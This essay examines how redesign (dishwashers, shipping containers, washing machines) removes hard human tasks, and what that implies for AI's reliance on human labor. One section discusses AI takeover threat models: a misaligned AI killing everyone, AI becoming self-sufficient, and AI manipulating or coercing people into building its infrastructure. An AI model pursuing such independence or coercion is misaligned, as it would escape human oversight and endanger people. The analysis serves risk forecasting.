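# Removing hard human tasks by redesigning the process, and what it means for AI's dependence on human labor

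## Removing a task instead of automating it

A dishwasher sprays hot water and detergent over racks of plates in a closed box, and gets them about as clean as a person at a sink would. The person picks up one plate at a time, sees where food has stuck, rubs harder there and takes care not to drop anything. The dishwasher has no hands or eyes. Its designers changed the process so that plates no longer needed scrubbing, and therefore did not have to work out how to scrub a plate the way people do.

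Much hard manual work in kitchens, ports and offices and on farms has ended this way. The pattern matters for artificial intelligence, which depends on chips, buildings and power stations that people make and maintain. If redesign can remove some of that work without any machine acquiring the skill to do it, AI may be closer to doing without people than we would estimate by listing the tasks people still do and asking when a machine will be able to do each one.

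A *step*, or task, is one piece of work that a process needs in its present design. To *automate* a step is to have a machine perform it as it stands, as a robot would if it stood at the sink and scrubbed each plate. To *bypass* a step is to redesign the product, the materials, the surroundings or the whole process so that the step is no longer needed in its old form. A designer can bypass a step by *simplifying* it, which means replacing it with an easier one that a machine can do, or by *eliminating* it, which means leaving nothing in its place. A dishwasher simplifies scrubbing by replacing it with a fixed cycle of spray, and it eliminates the search for dirty patches because the spray hits everything. To *relocate* a step is to move it to other people, who still do it by hand, as when a canteen needs fewer kitchen staff because diners scrape their own plates. A *residual human step* is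 any work that people still do once the machine or the new design is in place, such as loading the dishwasher.

These labels depend on how finely the process is divided into steps. A dishwasher automates the step "get the plates clean", but it replaces the step "scrub the plate" with something easier. The finer division is more useful here because it shows what the machine would have had to do if nobody had changed the job.

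"Bypass" also has a different meaning in the economics of work. *The Machines Are Not So Easy to Ride* (Simons, 2019) uses it to describe a scheme drawn from the labor economist David Autor and his co-authors, in which computers complement highly skilled workers, substitute for many in the middle and bypass low-skilled ones such as waiters and janitors. In that scheme the technology leaves the bypassed worker's job unchanged, whereas bypassing a step changes the job or ends it.

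### Earlier versions of the idea

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of redesign *enveloping*. In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) extended the term to any surroundings that people shape so that a limited machine can work in them. A dishwasher or washing machine comes with its envelope built in, and in industry the factory building long served as one. He argued that enveloping had since spread far beyond appliances and factories, and that drones and driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because the world had come to suit them, not because they had become much more intelligent.

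Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explains in more detail why enveloping works. He rates tasks by complexity, the amount of computation they take in steps and memory, and by difficulty, the amount of skill they take. Switching on a light is low on both, and ironing a shirt is high on both. Tying a shoelace takes few steps but a good deal of dexterity. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so a designer does best to change the surroundings to turn difficult tasks into complex ones, even if they then take many more steps. A dishwasher, for example, is a waterproof box in which a simple machine can wash dishes, so no humanoid robot has to stand at the sink. The more capable the machine is, the less of an envelope it needs.

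Floridi is not quite consistent about washing dishes. He lists it among the fine motor skills, then classes it as long but easy because even a philosopher can do it. A task that is easy for a person may be very hard for a robot, and the dishwasher is useful because of that gap. His ironing example is clearer. A team at Carlos III University of Madrid built TEO, a robot 1.8 meters tall that could iron shirts, provided somebody first put the shirt on the board. Floridi doubted that such androids were the future of housework and expected box-like machines that take in wrinkled clothes and return them ironed.

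It is easy to lose track of which task a redesign has removed, as Floridi's example of shoes shows. He cites the head of Adidas, who said in 2017 that no technology existed for putting the lace into a shoe and that workers did it all by hand. Floridi then discusses a 2016 Nike shoe that adjusts itself to the foot with a sensor, a battery, a motor and a cable. That design removes the wearer's task of tying laces, but the Adidas problem was the factory's task of threading them. The motor and other added parts presumably give the factory more to assemble.

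Autor explains that engineers control the environment to suit machines because machines handle the unexpected poorly. He compares this with machine learning, in which the machine improves until it can handle the environment as it is.

Among economists' and engineers' versions of this idea, the one that bears most directly on forecasts is "task simplification", from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), a study of which American jobs computers might take over. Frey and Osborne held that three kinds of work would resist computers for a decade or two: work that needs fine perception and manipulation, creative work, and work that depends on dealing with people. But they added that engineers can get around some of these obstacles by reducing the variation between repetitions of a task. A building site is irregular and exposed to the weather. Prefabrication, which was spreading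 in Japan, moves part of the construction into a factory, where robots can do it under controlled conditions. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot firm that Amazon bought in 2012, handled warehouse navigation by sticking bar codes on the floor.

These accounts overlap a good deal but differ in scope. Floridi's concept centers on the machine's surroundings and extends to whole societies, and he worries partly that people will end up adapting to their devices. Autor describes a choice an engineer can make. Frey and Osborne focus on variation. Their main example, the assembly line, made the work of the artisan's shop simple enough for unskilled people, so an easier step does not always go to a machine. Bypassing is broader than any of the three because it also covers changes to the product and its materials, and cases where a step disappears. Floridi comes close to this when he remarks that the makers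 of autonomous vehicles are removing the driving seat instead of putting a robot in it.

Driving is also a reason to be cautious about the whole idea, because nobody needs to rebuild a machine's surroundings if the machine improves fast enough. In 2003, Autor and his colleagues gave city driving as an example of work too irregular to program. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne thought it was largely understood, and gave some of the credit to detailed maps stored in the car, a sort of enveloping that made navigation far simpler. But Waymo's robotaxis now work on ordinary streets, among ordinary drivers, and much of the progress came from better software.

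### Weak links and task lists

A *weak link* is a step that limits the output of a whole process however well the other steps go. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal, the O-ring, failed. It would have exploded even if every other part had been flawless. Economists now apply the idea to automation, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes recent growth models that differ on how much weak links would hold back an economy in which AI does most of the work.

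Because of weak links, a *task list*, an inventory of the steps people do now, seems to measure how far a process is from full automation. Suppose a factory has a hundred steps and machines can do ninety-nine. If the last one is necessary and only a person can do it, the factory stops when people leave. So one finds the hardest remaining step and asks how long it will take to build a machine for it.

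Frey and Osborne used a rule of this kind. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand, using O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks and skills. They counted an occupation as automatable only if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do every one of its tasks. They tried to allow for tasks being simplified, but they could only account for redesigns they could think of.

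To extend the labels to 702 occupations, the study used nine ratings from the same database, including finger dexterity and manual dexterity. The manual dexterity scale runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges into crates at speed, to open-heart surgery. These ratings describe what a job demands of the person doing it, so they are a sensible guide to how hard the job would be to automate as it stands, but a poor one to whether the process could be redesigned so that the job isn't needed. For example, the study lists the human dishwasher as an occupation open to computerisation because it requires little social intelligence. But a dishwashing machine cleans with a spray arm instead of hands, so the worker's dexterity score would not help predict whether such a machine could succeed.

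Such lists can also go wrong in other ways. Frey and Osborne mention earlier attempts to use O\*NET data to rank occupations by how easily firms could move them abroad. Some ranked lawyers and judges among the easiest to move, and data entry clerks among those that were nearly impossible to move.

### Why dependence on people matters for AI risk

Some researchers fear that a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, could kill everyone. The AI's need for human labor is a practical obstacle to this. Chips fail, power lines come down, and cooling systems break. If people do the repairs, an AI that killed them would stop running soon afterwards.

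*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a January post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, turned this into a milestone that one can try to forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their supporting physical infrastructure that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The systems must repair and in time replace whatever wears out. They must also multiply, which at first might only take more efficient software but would eventually require quartz from mines, silicon wafers, finished chips, new buildings and more power.

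The definition is demanding, and it concerns what is in place as well as what AI could do in principle. If AI could run power stations through robots, but too few robots existed and people still ran the stations, the AI population would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate their operations soon after AI is able to run them. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach the milestone within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated it with her, expects it to take much longer.

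An AI that depends on people can't kill everyone and keep running, but that dependence gives people only limited protection. Cotra points out that AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. The argument that dependence protects people also assumes an AI that looks ahead and whose plans require it to keep running. A reckless system, or one that could achieve its goal before the power failed, would have less reason to avoid killing the people it depends on.

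AI systems could also reach stages short of full independence. In Cotra and Lee's Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests asking how many people a given population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could simply follow an AI's directions. She thinks one or more of these weaker milestones will matter more directly for policy. They also matter for bypassing, because a redesign that lets an untrained person do a specialist's work makes the specialist easier to replace, even though the number of human steps stays the same.

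A list of the steps that people still do describes the present process accurately, but it may overstate how far AI is from independence. It doesn't distinguish steps that require a person from steps that a person does only because wages are low and nobody has bothered to redesign the work. Cotra expects a period of this uncertainty, when robots are common, people still do odd jobs throughout the AI industry, and nobody is sure how irreplaceable those people are.

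A list of today's work could also understate how much AI depends on human labor, because it leaves out the steps a redesign adds. People have also done the redesigning so far. Floridi ties the future of enveloping to human ingenuity, and in his 2011 essay he said that it had nothing to do with speculation about a super AI taking over the world. Asking whether AI could bypass its own need for people extends his concept beyond what he intended. To bypass that need, an AI would have to find the redesign and get a person or a robot to build it.

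### What to count

Past cases can help with the question only if one keeps the different outcomes apart, since "the machine replaced the worker" can describe almost any of them. A tally does this. It records which hard steps machines automated and which ones designers simplified, eliminated or relocated, and then which new steps fell to people as a result. For a dishwasher in a private home it looks like this:

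| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Rinsing, which is still a matter of running clean water over the plate |
| Simplified | Scrubbing, which gave way to a fixed cycle of spray and detergent |
| Eliminated | Searching each plate for dirt; drying with a towel, where the machine's heat is enough |
| Relocated | None |
| New human steps | Loading the racks, adding detergent, cleaning the filter, repairing the machine |

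Automating, simplifying or eliminating a task can reduce the need for human labor, but relocating it only changes who does the work. When a canteen's diners scrape their own plates, the wage bill falls, which may be all the owner cares about, but the amount of human work stays about the same. A process is independent of humans only if it would continue with everyone gone, and the diners would be gone along with the kitchen staff. Likewise, a data center that buys its spare parts from a factory full of workers still depends on human labor.

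The last row of the table counts against independence from human labor, and it is the easiest to forget. Simons gives the example of automatic road tolls, which were originally meant to replace the person in the booth with a simple device. But reading number plates reliably required links to other systems, including police databases, and when hackers got into toll transponders, new human oversight could become necessary. By his account, video tollbooths ended up costing more than staffed ones.

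## Shipping containers and the work of loading ships

Until the late 1950s, most manufactured goods crossed the sea as *break-bulk* cargo, which means separate crates, sacks, barrels and cartons that dockworkers handled piece by piece. Containers ended most of this work in the big American ports within about twenty years. Shippers began packing goods into large metal boxes of a few standard sizes, and cranes moved the boxes without anyone opening them. Nobody built a machine that could do what the dockworkers had done in a ship's hold.

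### How a gang loaded a ship

Trucks brought the goods to the pier, often days before the ship sailed. The U.S. Supreme Court described the next steps in *NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association*, a 1980 case about containers. Longshoremen (dockworkers) took the cargo off the truck piece by piece, checked it, sorted it and put it on pallets. They drove the pallets to the ship's side by forklift and lifted them into the hold with a sling or hook. According to a review of two container histories in The New York Review of Books, a second crew in the hold then unloaded each pallet and stowed every item separately. At the other end of the voyage, longshoremen did all this in reverse, and they had to empty the ship before anyone could reload it. One small ship carried 5,015 tons of cargo in 194,582 separate items, an average of 50 to 60 pounds each.

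The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), a contract between West Coast shipping employers and the dockworkers' union, set the size of the gangs that loaded and unloaded ships. The basic gang had a boss, a winch driver, a hatch tender, two men for the slings and four in the hold. If the gang had to handle the cargo by hand, the employer added two men for unloading or four for loading. Loading presumably needed more men because packing a hold is harder than emptying one.

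In *The San Francisco Waterfront*, Herb Mills, who worked as a longshoreman there, explains that the men wanted a tight stow, with as little empty space as possible. A tight stow earned more money per voyage and kept the cargo from shifting at sea and endangering the ship. Packing was hard because the deck sloped, and pillars and beams got in the way. The men had to judge by eye where an odd-sized piece would fit, while following a plan that kept each port's cargo in its own area. They wedged the gaps with loose timber, called dunnage, and finally filled the space just under the deck above by hand with the lightest cargo they could get.

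The pieces varied widely. Among the food shipments alone, Mills lists 25-pound boxes of Norwegian sardines, 100-pound cartons of frozen meat and 750-pound barrels of Greek olives. The winch driver sometimes couldn't see the men below and had to rely on signals from the hatch tender.

Winches, pallets and forklifts had already taken over much of the lifting and carrying, but Hapag-Lloyd's *Cargo Handling in the 1950s and 1960s* describes men still stacking sacks and barrels in the hold and securing them with posts, boards and wedges. A machine that automated this stowing without changing it would have had to recognize each piece, grip it without crushing it, decide where it should go and fit it into a space that differed from ship to ship.

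Even a stronger crane on the wharf was hard to justify, because large packages did not arrive at any one berth often enough to pay for it, as the US Army manual *Water Transportation, Stevedoring and Stowing* (1942) explains. As late as 1957, a National Academy of Sciences study, *Cargo Ship Loading*, analyzed loading at several American ports and looked for improvements within the break-bulk system. It concluded that the system was running below its capability. That may well have been true, but abandoning the system brought a much larger gain.

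### One consignment through a container port

On April 26, 1956, the converted tanker *Ideal-X* left Newark for Houston with 58 aluminum truck bodies on a raised deck. Malcom McLean, who ran a trucking business in North Carolina, had arranged the voyage. In Houston, trucks took the boxes straight to their destinations.

In *The Box* (second edition, 2016), the standard history of the container, the economist Marc Levinson illustrates the mature system by following a load of coffeemakers from a factory in Malaysia to a warehouse in Ohio. Workers pack the coffeemakers into a container at the factory, and a ship carries it 9,000 miles to Los Angeles in 23 days. There a crane operator lowers a steel frame, called a spreader, which locks onto the container's four top corners. The crane swings the container ashore and sets it on a vehicle, and another crane stacks it in the yard. A day later it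 is on a train to Chicago, where it moves to a truck for the last leg. The journey can take as little as 28 days, and most likely nobody has touched the coffeemakers or opened the container on the way.

If the same coffeemakers had shipped as break-bulk cargo, dockworkers at the first pier would have unloaded them from a truck, put them on pallets, and taken them off the pallets in the hold. Workers at the second pier would have handled them the same way before someone loaded them onto a train. The container eliminated the sorting, the pallets and the storage shed at both ports, so workers no longer had to lift each carton repeatedly.

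Containers made stowing much easier. Someone still has to keep the ship stable and make sure the boxes for the next port aren't at the bottom, but because the boxes come in a few standard sizes and have known weights, a computer can plan this before the ship arrives. A crane operator then puts each box in its assigned slot. In Floridi's terms, a difficult task has become a complex one. The container also works as an envelope, although it surrounds the cargo and not the machine. The sardines and olive barrels are still awkward to handle, but the crane only has to deal with the outside of the box. Once every package was large, a heavy crane on the wharf was worth buying.

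### How large the gains were

Loading the *Ideal-X* for the first voyage cost 15.8 cents a ton, about one thirty-seventh of the $5.83 a ton it then cost to load loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship. The 15.8 cents covers only loading, so it presumably leaves out the money spent on the boxes, on converting the ship and on packing the goods.

The Geography of Transport Systems, an online reference work that draws on research by Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, puts the productivity of dock labor at 1.7 tons per hour in 1965 and 30 tons per hour in 1970–71, nearly eighteen times as much. Insurance on trade between Australia and Europe fell from 24 pence a ton to 4, in decimal currency, because locked containers were harder to steal from and less cargo broke.

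Container ships also spent far less time in port than conventional ships. The Supreme Court cited one estimate that loading or unloading took 36 to 48 hours for a container ship and seven or eight days for a conventional ship, and another that it took eight hours for a container ship and three days for a conventional one. By a third estimate, container ships spent 25 percent of their time in port and conventional ships 60 percent.

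A widely repeated figure for cargo-handling productivity in 1976 is almost certainly wrong. Marine Link's *Industry Reflects on Container Ship Success* (2006) reports research by the shipping line Matson that the industry handled 0.627 tons per man-hour in 1959 and "4,234 tons per man hour" in 1976. No port could have reached the second figure, because even a whole crane moves only 1,000 tons an hour at the top rate Levinson gives, 40 boxes an hour at 25 tons each. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Loading Break-bulk Cargo, Port of New Orleans, early 20th Century* gives 500 tons an hour for a modern crane. More than one person works on the operation, so the tonnage per man-hour is lower still. Matson's figure was probably 4.234 tons, with a comma printed for the decimal point, which would mean productivity rose almost sevenfold in 17 years.

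Port-wide data support the smaller number. The economist Benjamin Bridgman, of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, collected employers' records of hours worked and tonnage handled. His Pacific Coast figures in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (2021) imply that tons per hour nearly tripled between 1966 and 1975 and rose about elevenfold between 1960 and 1988.

In New York and New Jersey, though, Bridgman found that output per hour rose only 38 percent between 1966 and 1970, far less than the eighteenfold gain from containers. A rough calculation suggests why. Containers carried about 3 percent of New York's general cargo in 1966 and 31 percent by 1970. If longshoremen handled loose cargo at 1.7 tons an hour throughout and containers at 30, average output per hour would have risen by about 37 percent, and loose cargo would still have taken up about 98 percent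 of the hours in 1970. The close match with Bridgman's figure is partly luck, since the two rates don't describe New York in particular. But the calculation shows why a huge improvement in one method can barely raise average output while the old method is still in use.

### What had to change together

A metal box alone would have saved little. McLean's engineers had to fit the *Ideal-X* with a metal grid to hold the boxes, strengthen the truck bodies, modify the cranes and devise new lifting hooks. The Coast Guard, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping all had to approve. The design that lasted came a year later, as the maritime historian Brian Cudahy explains in *TR News* (2006). McLean's company rebuilt a wartime cargo ship, the *Gateway City*, to hold containers stacked in racks below deck. It was shorter than the *Ideal-X* but held 226 boxes.

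Ports had to change even more. A break-bulk pier needed sheds to keep cargo dry but could be fairly small, because ships unloaded slowly. Container terminals need good road and rail links and open ground for thousands of boxes. *Containerization and the Operational Characteristics of Transport Terminals*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, explains that ships now unload so much so quickly that trains and trucks can't take it all away immediately. Manhattan and Brooklyn had 283 working piers in the mid-1950s, with narrow streets behind them and no room for such terminals. Few people expected the change. According to the Journal of Commerce, New York officials announced a new pier for break-bulk cargo and passengers a few days after the *Ideal-X* first sailed. By 1970 the city's docks handled a fiftieth of the tonnage they had moved in 1960, because most of the trade had gone across the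 harbor to New Jersey.

Each shipping line at first used its own container size, with lengths ranging from 15 to 40 feet, so it could handle only its own containers and had to bring the empty ones back. The US Maritime Administration adopted standard lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet in 1961, and the international standards body ratified them in 1964. A full set of standards, including the corner fittings that let any crane lift any container, took until 1970.

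Older shipping companies thought containers suited only a few domestic routes. Cudahy dates the end of that view to April 1966, when McLean's company sent the *Fairland* across the North Atlantic. The Vietnam War also helped containers spread. Break-bulk deliveries had overwhelmed the ports of Saigon and Da Nang, and the US military turned to containers to clear the backlog.

### The agreements with the unions

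The dockworkers' unions could close every port on a coast, so employers needed their consent to change how the work was done. Employers on the Pacific Coast got that consent in October 1960, when the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association.

The agreement let employers change working methods, bring in labor-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need, provided that they did not impose an onerous workload on any individual. It also ended "multiple handling", so goods that arrived at the pier on a pallet could go to the ship without longshoremen having to handle them again first. Eliminating this step took no machine, because only the old working rules had required it.

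In return, the employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already set aside. The fund guaranteed registered longshoremen a minimum number of paid hours if the new methods cut their work, but not if a decline in trade did. It also paid for benefits such as early retirement. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

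Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, estimates that the agreement had saved employers about $200 million by 1966, compared with roughly $29 million for the workers. He also describes the slack it was meant to remove, with four men in a gang of eight working while the other four drank coffee and played cards. Men over 62 could retire with a bonus of $7,920. Younger men were less happy, and more than a third of the members voted against the deal. Some complained that sling loads had become much heavier, so at least part of the early saving came from harder work rather than better methods.

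Bridgman points out that the 1960 agreement does not mention containers, although a 2019 letter from the Pacific Maritime Association, the employers' group, described containerization as part of it. The agreement gave employers a general right to change their methods and set a precedent for paying longshoremen a share of the savings, and both mattered a great deal once containers arrived.

The agreement also did not settle who would pack the containers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) traces the longshore strike of 1971–72, which closed the Pacific ports for 134 days and was then the longest in American history, largely to this dispute. The ILWU wanted its members to pack and unpack containers near the docks, but warehouse workers in the Teamsters union were already doing much of that work. The settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and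 imposed a tax of $1 a ton on cargo that other workers had packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. Within months a federal judge ruled the tax illegal.

On the Atlantic Coast, the separate International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) tried to keep the packing work on the pier. By 1974 its contract required ILA members to pack or unpack at the pier any shipping-company container that anyone other than the cargo owner's own employees would otherwise have packed or unpacked within 50 miles of the port. The shipping company owed $1,000 for each container handled in violation of the rule. About 80 percent of containers still passed through unopened. Longshoremen packed or emptied the other 20 percent, even when inland workers repeated the work.

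The National Labor Relations Board held that the rule was unlawful because longshoremen had never packed containers away from the pier. In 1980 the Supreme Court told the Board to reconsider, because the Board had looked at what the inland workers did rather than at what the longshoremen had lost. The case returned to the Court as *NLRB v. Int'l Longshoremen's Assn* (1985). So for more than a decade, a fifth of the containers at these ports went through a step that the technology had made unnecessary.

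### What happened to the dockworkers

In the decade after the Second World War, New York and London each had about 50,000 dockworkers. Most of those jobs disappeared, but employers seldom dismissed the people who held them. From 1966, ILA members in New York received pay for at least 1,400 hours a year whether or not there was work. Levinson (2012) reports in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* that a tax on containers was still funding payments to displaced New York longshoremen in 2005.

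British dockworkers also had unusual protection under the National Dock Labour Scheme, until Margaret Thatcher's government abolished it in 1989. Writing for the LSE, the economists Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Upward used census-linked records to compare a sample of dockworkers with similar men in other occupations from 1971 to 2011. The dockworkers did no worse than the other men. They were more likely to have a job in 1981, and the differences were small even after the scheme ended. But unskilled men in general fared very badly in Britain from the 1970s onward, so matching them did not mean doing well. The number of dock jobs also fell steeply. According to a reader's comment on the article, the number of registered dockworkers fell from 60,000 to fewer than 10,000 in about twenty years, mostly through voluntary redundancy.

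The harm to port districts lasted longer than the harm to the men in the sample. Districts with major ports had higher employment than other districts in 1971 but lower employment twenty years later, and they had not caught up after forty years. El-Sahli and Upward think the scheme contributed to this, because protecting workers at the old ports encouraged companies to build new ports elsewhere.

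### Why prices did not fall at first

Bridgman found that these large savings in labor did not make shipping much cheaper straight away. He used a government series on the cost of bringing imports into the United States, as a share of their value. This cost fell from 10 percent in 1965 to 6.7 percent in 1973, but most of the fall came in the first year, before American foreign trade used containers in any number. As containers came into wide use, the cost stayed flat. It fell less for goods that fit well in containers than for goods that did not.

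His explanation is that longshoremen captured much of the gain. In New York between 1966 and 1970, the rise in productivity would have cut labor cost per ton by 27 percent if ports had been fully competitive. Wages per ton, adjusted for the price of goods, fell by 22 percent, but payments such as the income guarantee rose, so total labor cost per ton fell by only 11 percent. Shippers could not avoid these costs by using another port, because a single union covered each coast. The guarantees shrank in the late 1970s and 1980s as the original longshoremen retired, and freight rates fell in the same period.

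Labor may be only part of the explanation. Bridgman notes that ports also had to buy cranes and land, that shipping lines had to replace their fleets, and that the oil shocks of the 1970s made sailing more expensive. His figures also conflict with Greenwald's summary for New York in *The Political Economy of Containerization*, in which dockside costs fell from as much as 50 percent of the total in 1950 to around 1 percent in 1975. The two measures differ, but a drop that large would be hard to reconcile with employers' records that show total labor cost per ton only 14 percent lower in 1975 than in 1966. Bridgman's data deserve more weight because they are much more detailed.

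Hours of work measure dependence on human labor better than prices do. A port in 1970 could need far fewer people for each container it moved and still charge nearly as much as before, because it was paying some longshoremen not to work. Someone looking only at freight rates would have missed the drop in labor for about a decade.

### What moved elsewhere and what people still do

Someone still has to pack the goods into the container. When a factory fills a container with its own product, this is simpler than stowing a ship, because the cartons are all alike, the floor is flat and nobody works under a moving hook. In the early 1970s, the great majority of the containers that ILWU members handled had been loaded at their point of origin. Smaller shippers send their goods to a *consolidator*, a firm that combines several customers' cargo in one container. Workers there still fit odd shapes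 together by hand, much as the holdmen did, but in a smaller space and further inland.

Longshoremen also used to keep track of the cargo, repair equipment and plan how to load each ship. Levinson explains that office workers with computers took over the planning and checking, while the warehouses and repair shops moved miles inland. But inspecting the cargo became harder. A customs officer who opens a container usually sees only a wall of cartons, and a ship can unload 9,000 large containers within hours.

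At the quay, people still have to secure the boxes. Workers join containers on deck with *twistlocks*, metal fittings that lock the corner of one box to the next, and brace the stacks with steel rods, a job called *lashing*. When a box comes ashore, someone usually has to remove the twistlocks from its bottom corners. Redesign has already reduced this work. Below deck, built-in guides hold most boxes in place without lashing, and some twistlocks now close by themselves when the crane sets a box down.

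Terminals have mostly automated the movement of boxes. By 2016, according to *The Box*, some operators drove their cranes by remote control from a windowless room, and some terminals used driverless vehicles and centrally controlled stacking cranes. These machines don't handle twistlocks. Engineers have built robots that can remove them, but in the mid-2020s people still did this by hand at many terminals, including some with no drivers in the yard.

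It is hard to tell how many of the remaining workers a port needs for technical reasons. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* mentions several West Coast automation projects since 2008 and puts average earnings for full-time registered workers at $243,000 in 2024. Such pay gives employers a strong reason to automate, but the union also bargains over which jobs its members keep. The remaining workers can still stop the whole port. In 2012, a strike by a few hundred office clerks in Southern California threatened about $1 billion of trade a day because thousands of dockworkers refused to cross their picket lines.

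The tally for a modern container port, compared with a break-bulk pier, is as follows.

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Planning the order of loading; checking cargo in at the gate; at some terminals, moving cargo between the ship's side and storage |
| Simplified | Stowing odd shapes in the hold, which gave way to placing standard boxes in assigned slots; attaching slings, which gave way to locking a spreader onto four corners; wedging cargo with timber, which gave way to twistlocks and rods |
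| Eliminated | Sorting goods and building pallets on the pier; storing them in sheds; handling each piece again at every change of vehicle |
| Relocated | Packing and unpacking, to factories, warehouses and consolidators; some repair work, to sites inland |
| New human steps | Operating or supervising the large cranes; lashing and handling twistlocks; maintaining the cranes, containers and software |

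## Washing machines and other household appliances

In American homes before the washing machine, Monday was traditionally laundry day, and the ironing could take up Tuesday as well. Somebody had to carry and heat the water, then scrub, wring, hang, iron and fold each piece. Pipes, machines, chemicals and new fabrics have since removed most of this work. Folding hardly changed until robots began to do it in the last few years.

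### From the washtub to the dryer

A gallon of water weighs more than eight pounds, and before homes had plumbing, someone had to fill and empty the tub for the wash and again for the rinse. At the end of the nineteenth century, Sears sold hand-cranked washers for between $2.50 and $4.25. These machines had no taps or drains, so people still filled and emptied them by hand, as the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains in Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*. They could wash four shirts at once, which may have saved time but probably not much effort. Pipes, drains and water heaters ended the work of hauling water and tending fires, and later washing machines depended on them.

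Scrubbing took more skill. On a washboard, a person could find the stain on a collar, rub harder there and stop before the cloth wore through. Some early machines rubbed the clothes, and others pushed or twirled them, but none could detect a stain. By the 1920s manufacturers had settled on the agitator, a shaft that turns in the middle of the tub and drives the clothes through the water. In a front-loading machine, a turning drum lifts and drops the clothes. In both designs, the tub is the machine's envelope in Floridi's sense, and all the cloth in it gets roughly the same treatment. As in a dishwasher, it therefore doesn't matter where the dirt is, but the machine washes clean cloth for as long as dirty cloth.

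Detergent replaced some of the rubbing. One end of each detergent molecule clings to grease and the other to water, so moderate movement is enough to remove the grease. Synthetic detergents also work in hard water, where soap leaves a scum.

The first electric washers were hand-cranked machines with a motor attached to the crank. The motor automated the cranking without changing it, although cranking was a task the earlier machine had created. Wringers, which squeezed the water out between rollers, were also turned by hand and later by motor, but somebody still had to feed in each piece. In 1938 Bendix introduced an automatic washer whose drum could also spin fast enough to throw the water out of the clothes, which made the wringer unnecessary. A timer moved the machine from one stage to the next. The washer remained too expensive for most households until after the Second World War.

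Dryers replaced the clothesline with hot air and a turning drum, so nobody had to peg out each piece. Ironing declined because manufacturers introduced synthetic no-iron fabrics in the early 1960s that come out of the wash fairly smooth. The Madrid robot TEO irons shirts, but shirts made of these fabrics hardly need ironing.

### The refrigerator and the car

An icebox needed regular deliveries of ice because the ice melted. A refrigerator does its own cooling, so it eliminated the deliveries, and households only had to pay for electricity instead. It also kept food for longer, which let households shop less often.

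But somebody then had to bring home several days' food at once. As more housewives learned to drive, businesses stopped delivering, particularly during the Depression. Customers now had to travel to the grocers, bakers and even doctors who used to come to the door. Cowan quotes a time-use expert who estimated in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

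Medicine eliminated far more work than the refrigerator did. Cowan suggests nursing may once have been the most time-consuming part of housework. A child with measles could need a month of care in bed, and pneumonia could mean six months of bed rest. Vaccines and antibiotics prevented many of these illnesses or cured them within days, which removed much of the nursing without anyone having to invent a machine to do it.

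### Who did the work before

Appliances spread as the number of servants in American homes fell. The country had about 1.85 million servants for 20.3 million households in 1910, and about 1.41 million for 24.4 million households in 1920. Between 1900 and 1920, the rate fell from 98.9 to 58 servants per thousand households. Cowan's article in Invention & Technology gives these rates as per thousand persons, but they match its totals only as rates per thousand households.

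The machines do not fully explain the decline in servants. Much of it probably came before they were common, since just over a quarter of families in Zanesville, Ohio, had an electric washer in 1926. New limits on immigration in the 1920s also cut off the largest source of domestic workers. Some households may have bought machines because they could no longer find a maid.

The electric washer put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business. Large steam-powered laundries had existed since the 1860s, and by the 1920s nearly every city neighborhood had one. But a washing machine was a one-time expense and the housewife's labor was free, so the washing moved back home. The machine made laundry much less effort, but women who had been sending their laundry out now spent more time on it.

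In *More Work for Mother*, Cowan (1985) argues that modern conveniences mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, while women kept their own share and had to meet higher standards. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, quotes Cowan's estimate that a housewife in 1950 could produce alone what one a century earlier had needed three or four helpers to produce.

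The standards rose in specific ways. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to go in the wash. Housewives began to change both sheets every week, instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. Teenagers began to change their underwear every day. Even no-iron fabrics added to the load, because families began to wash at home the shirts and skirts they had previously sent out.

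### Whether housework took less time

Cowan reports that time studies in the early twentieth century found that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of housework a week, and that surveys half a century later found the same. Women with full-time jobs did about 35 hours. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. But by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. If laundry still took about as many hours a week, she washed roughly nine times as much per hour.

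The early studies were small and used different definitions of work. Some counted an hour at the playground with the children as work, while others counted it as leisure. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey tried to produce figures that could be compared across the century. She linked historical time-diary studies of particular groups to estimates from modern time-use surveys.

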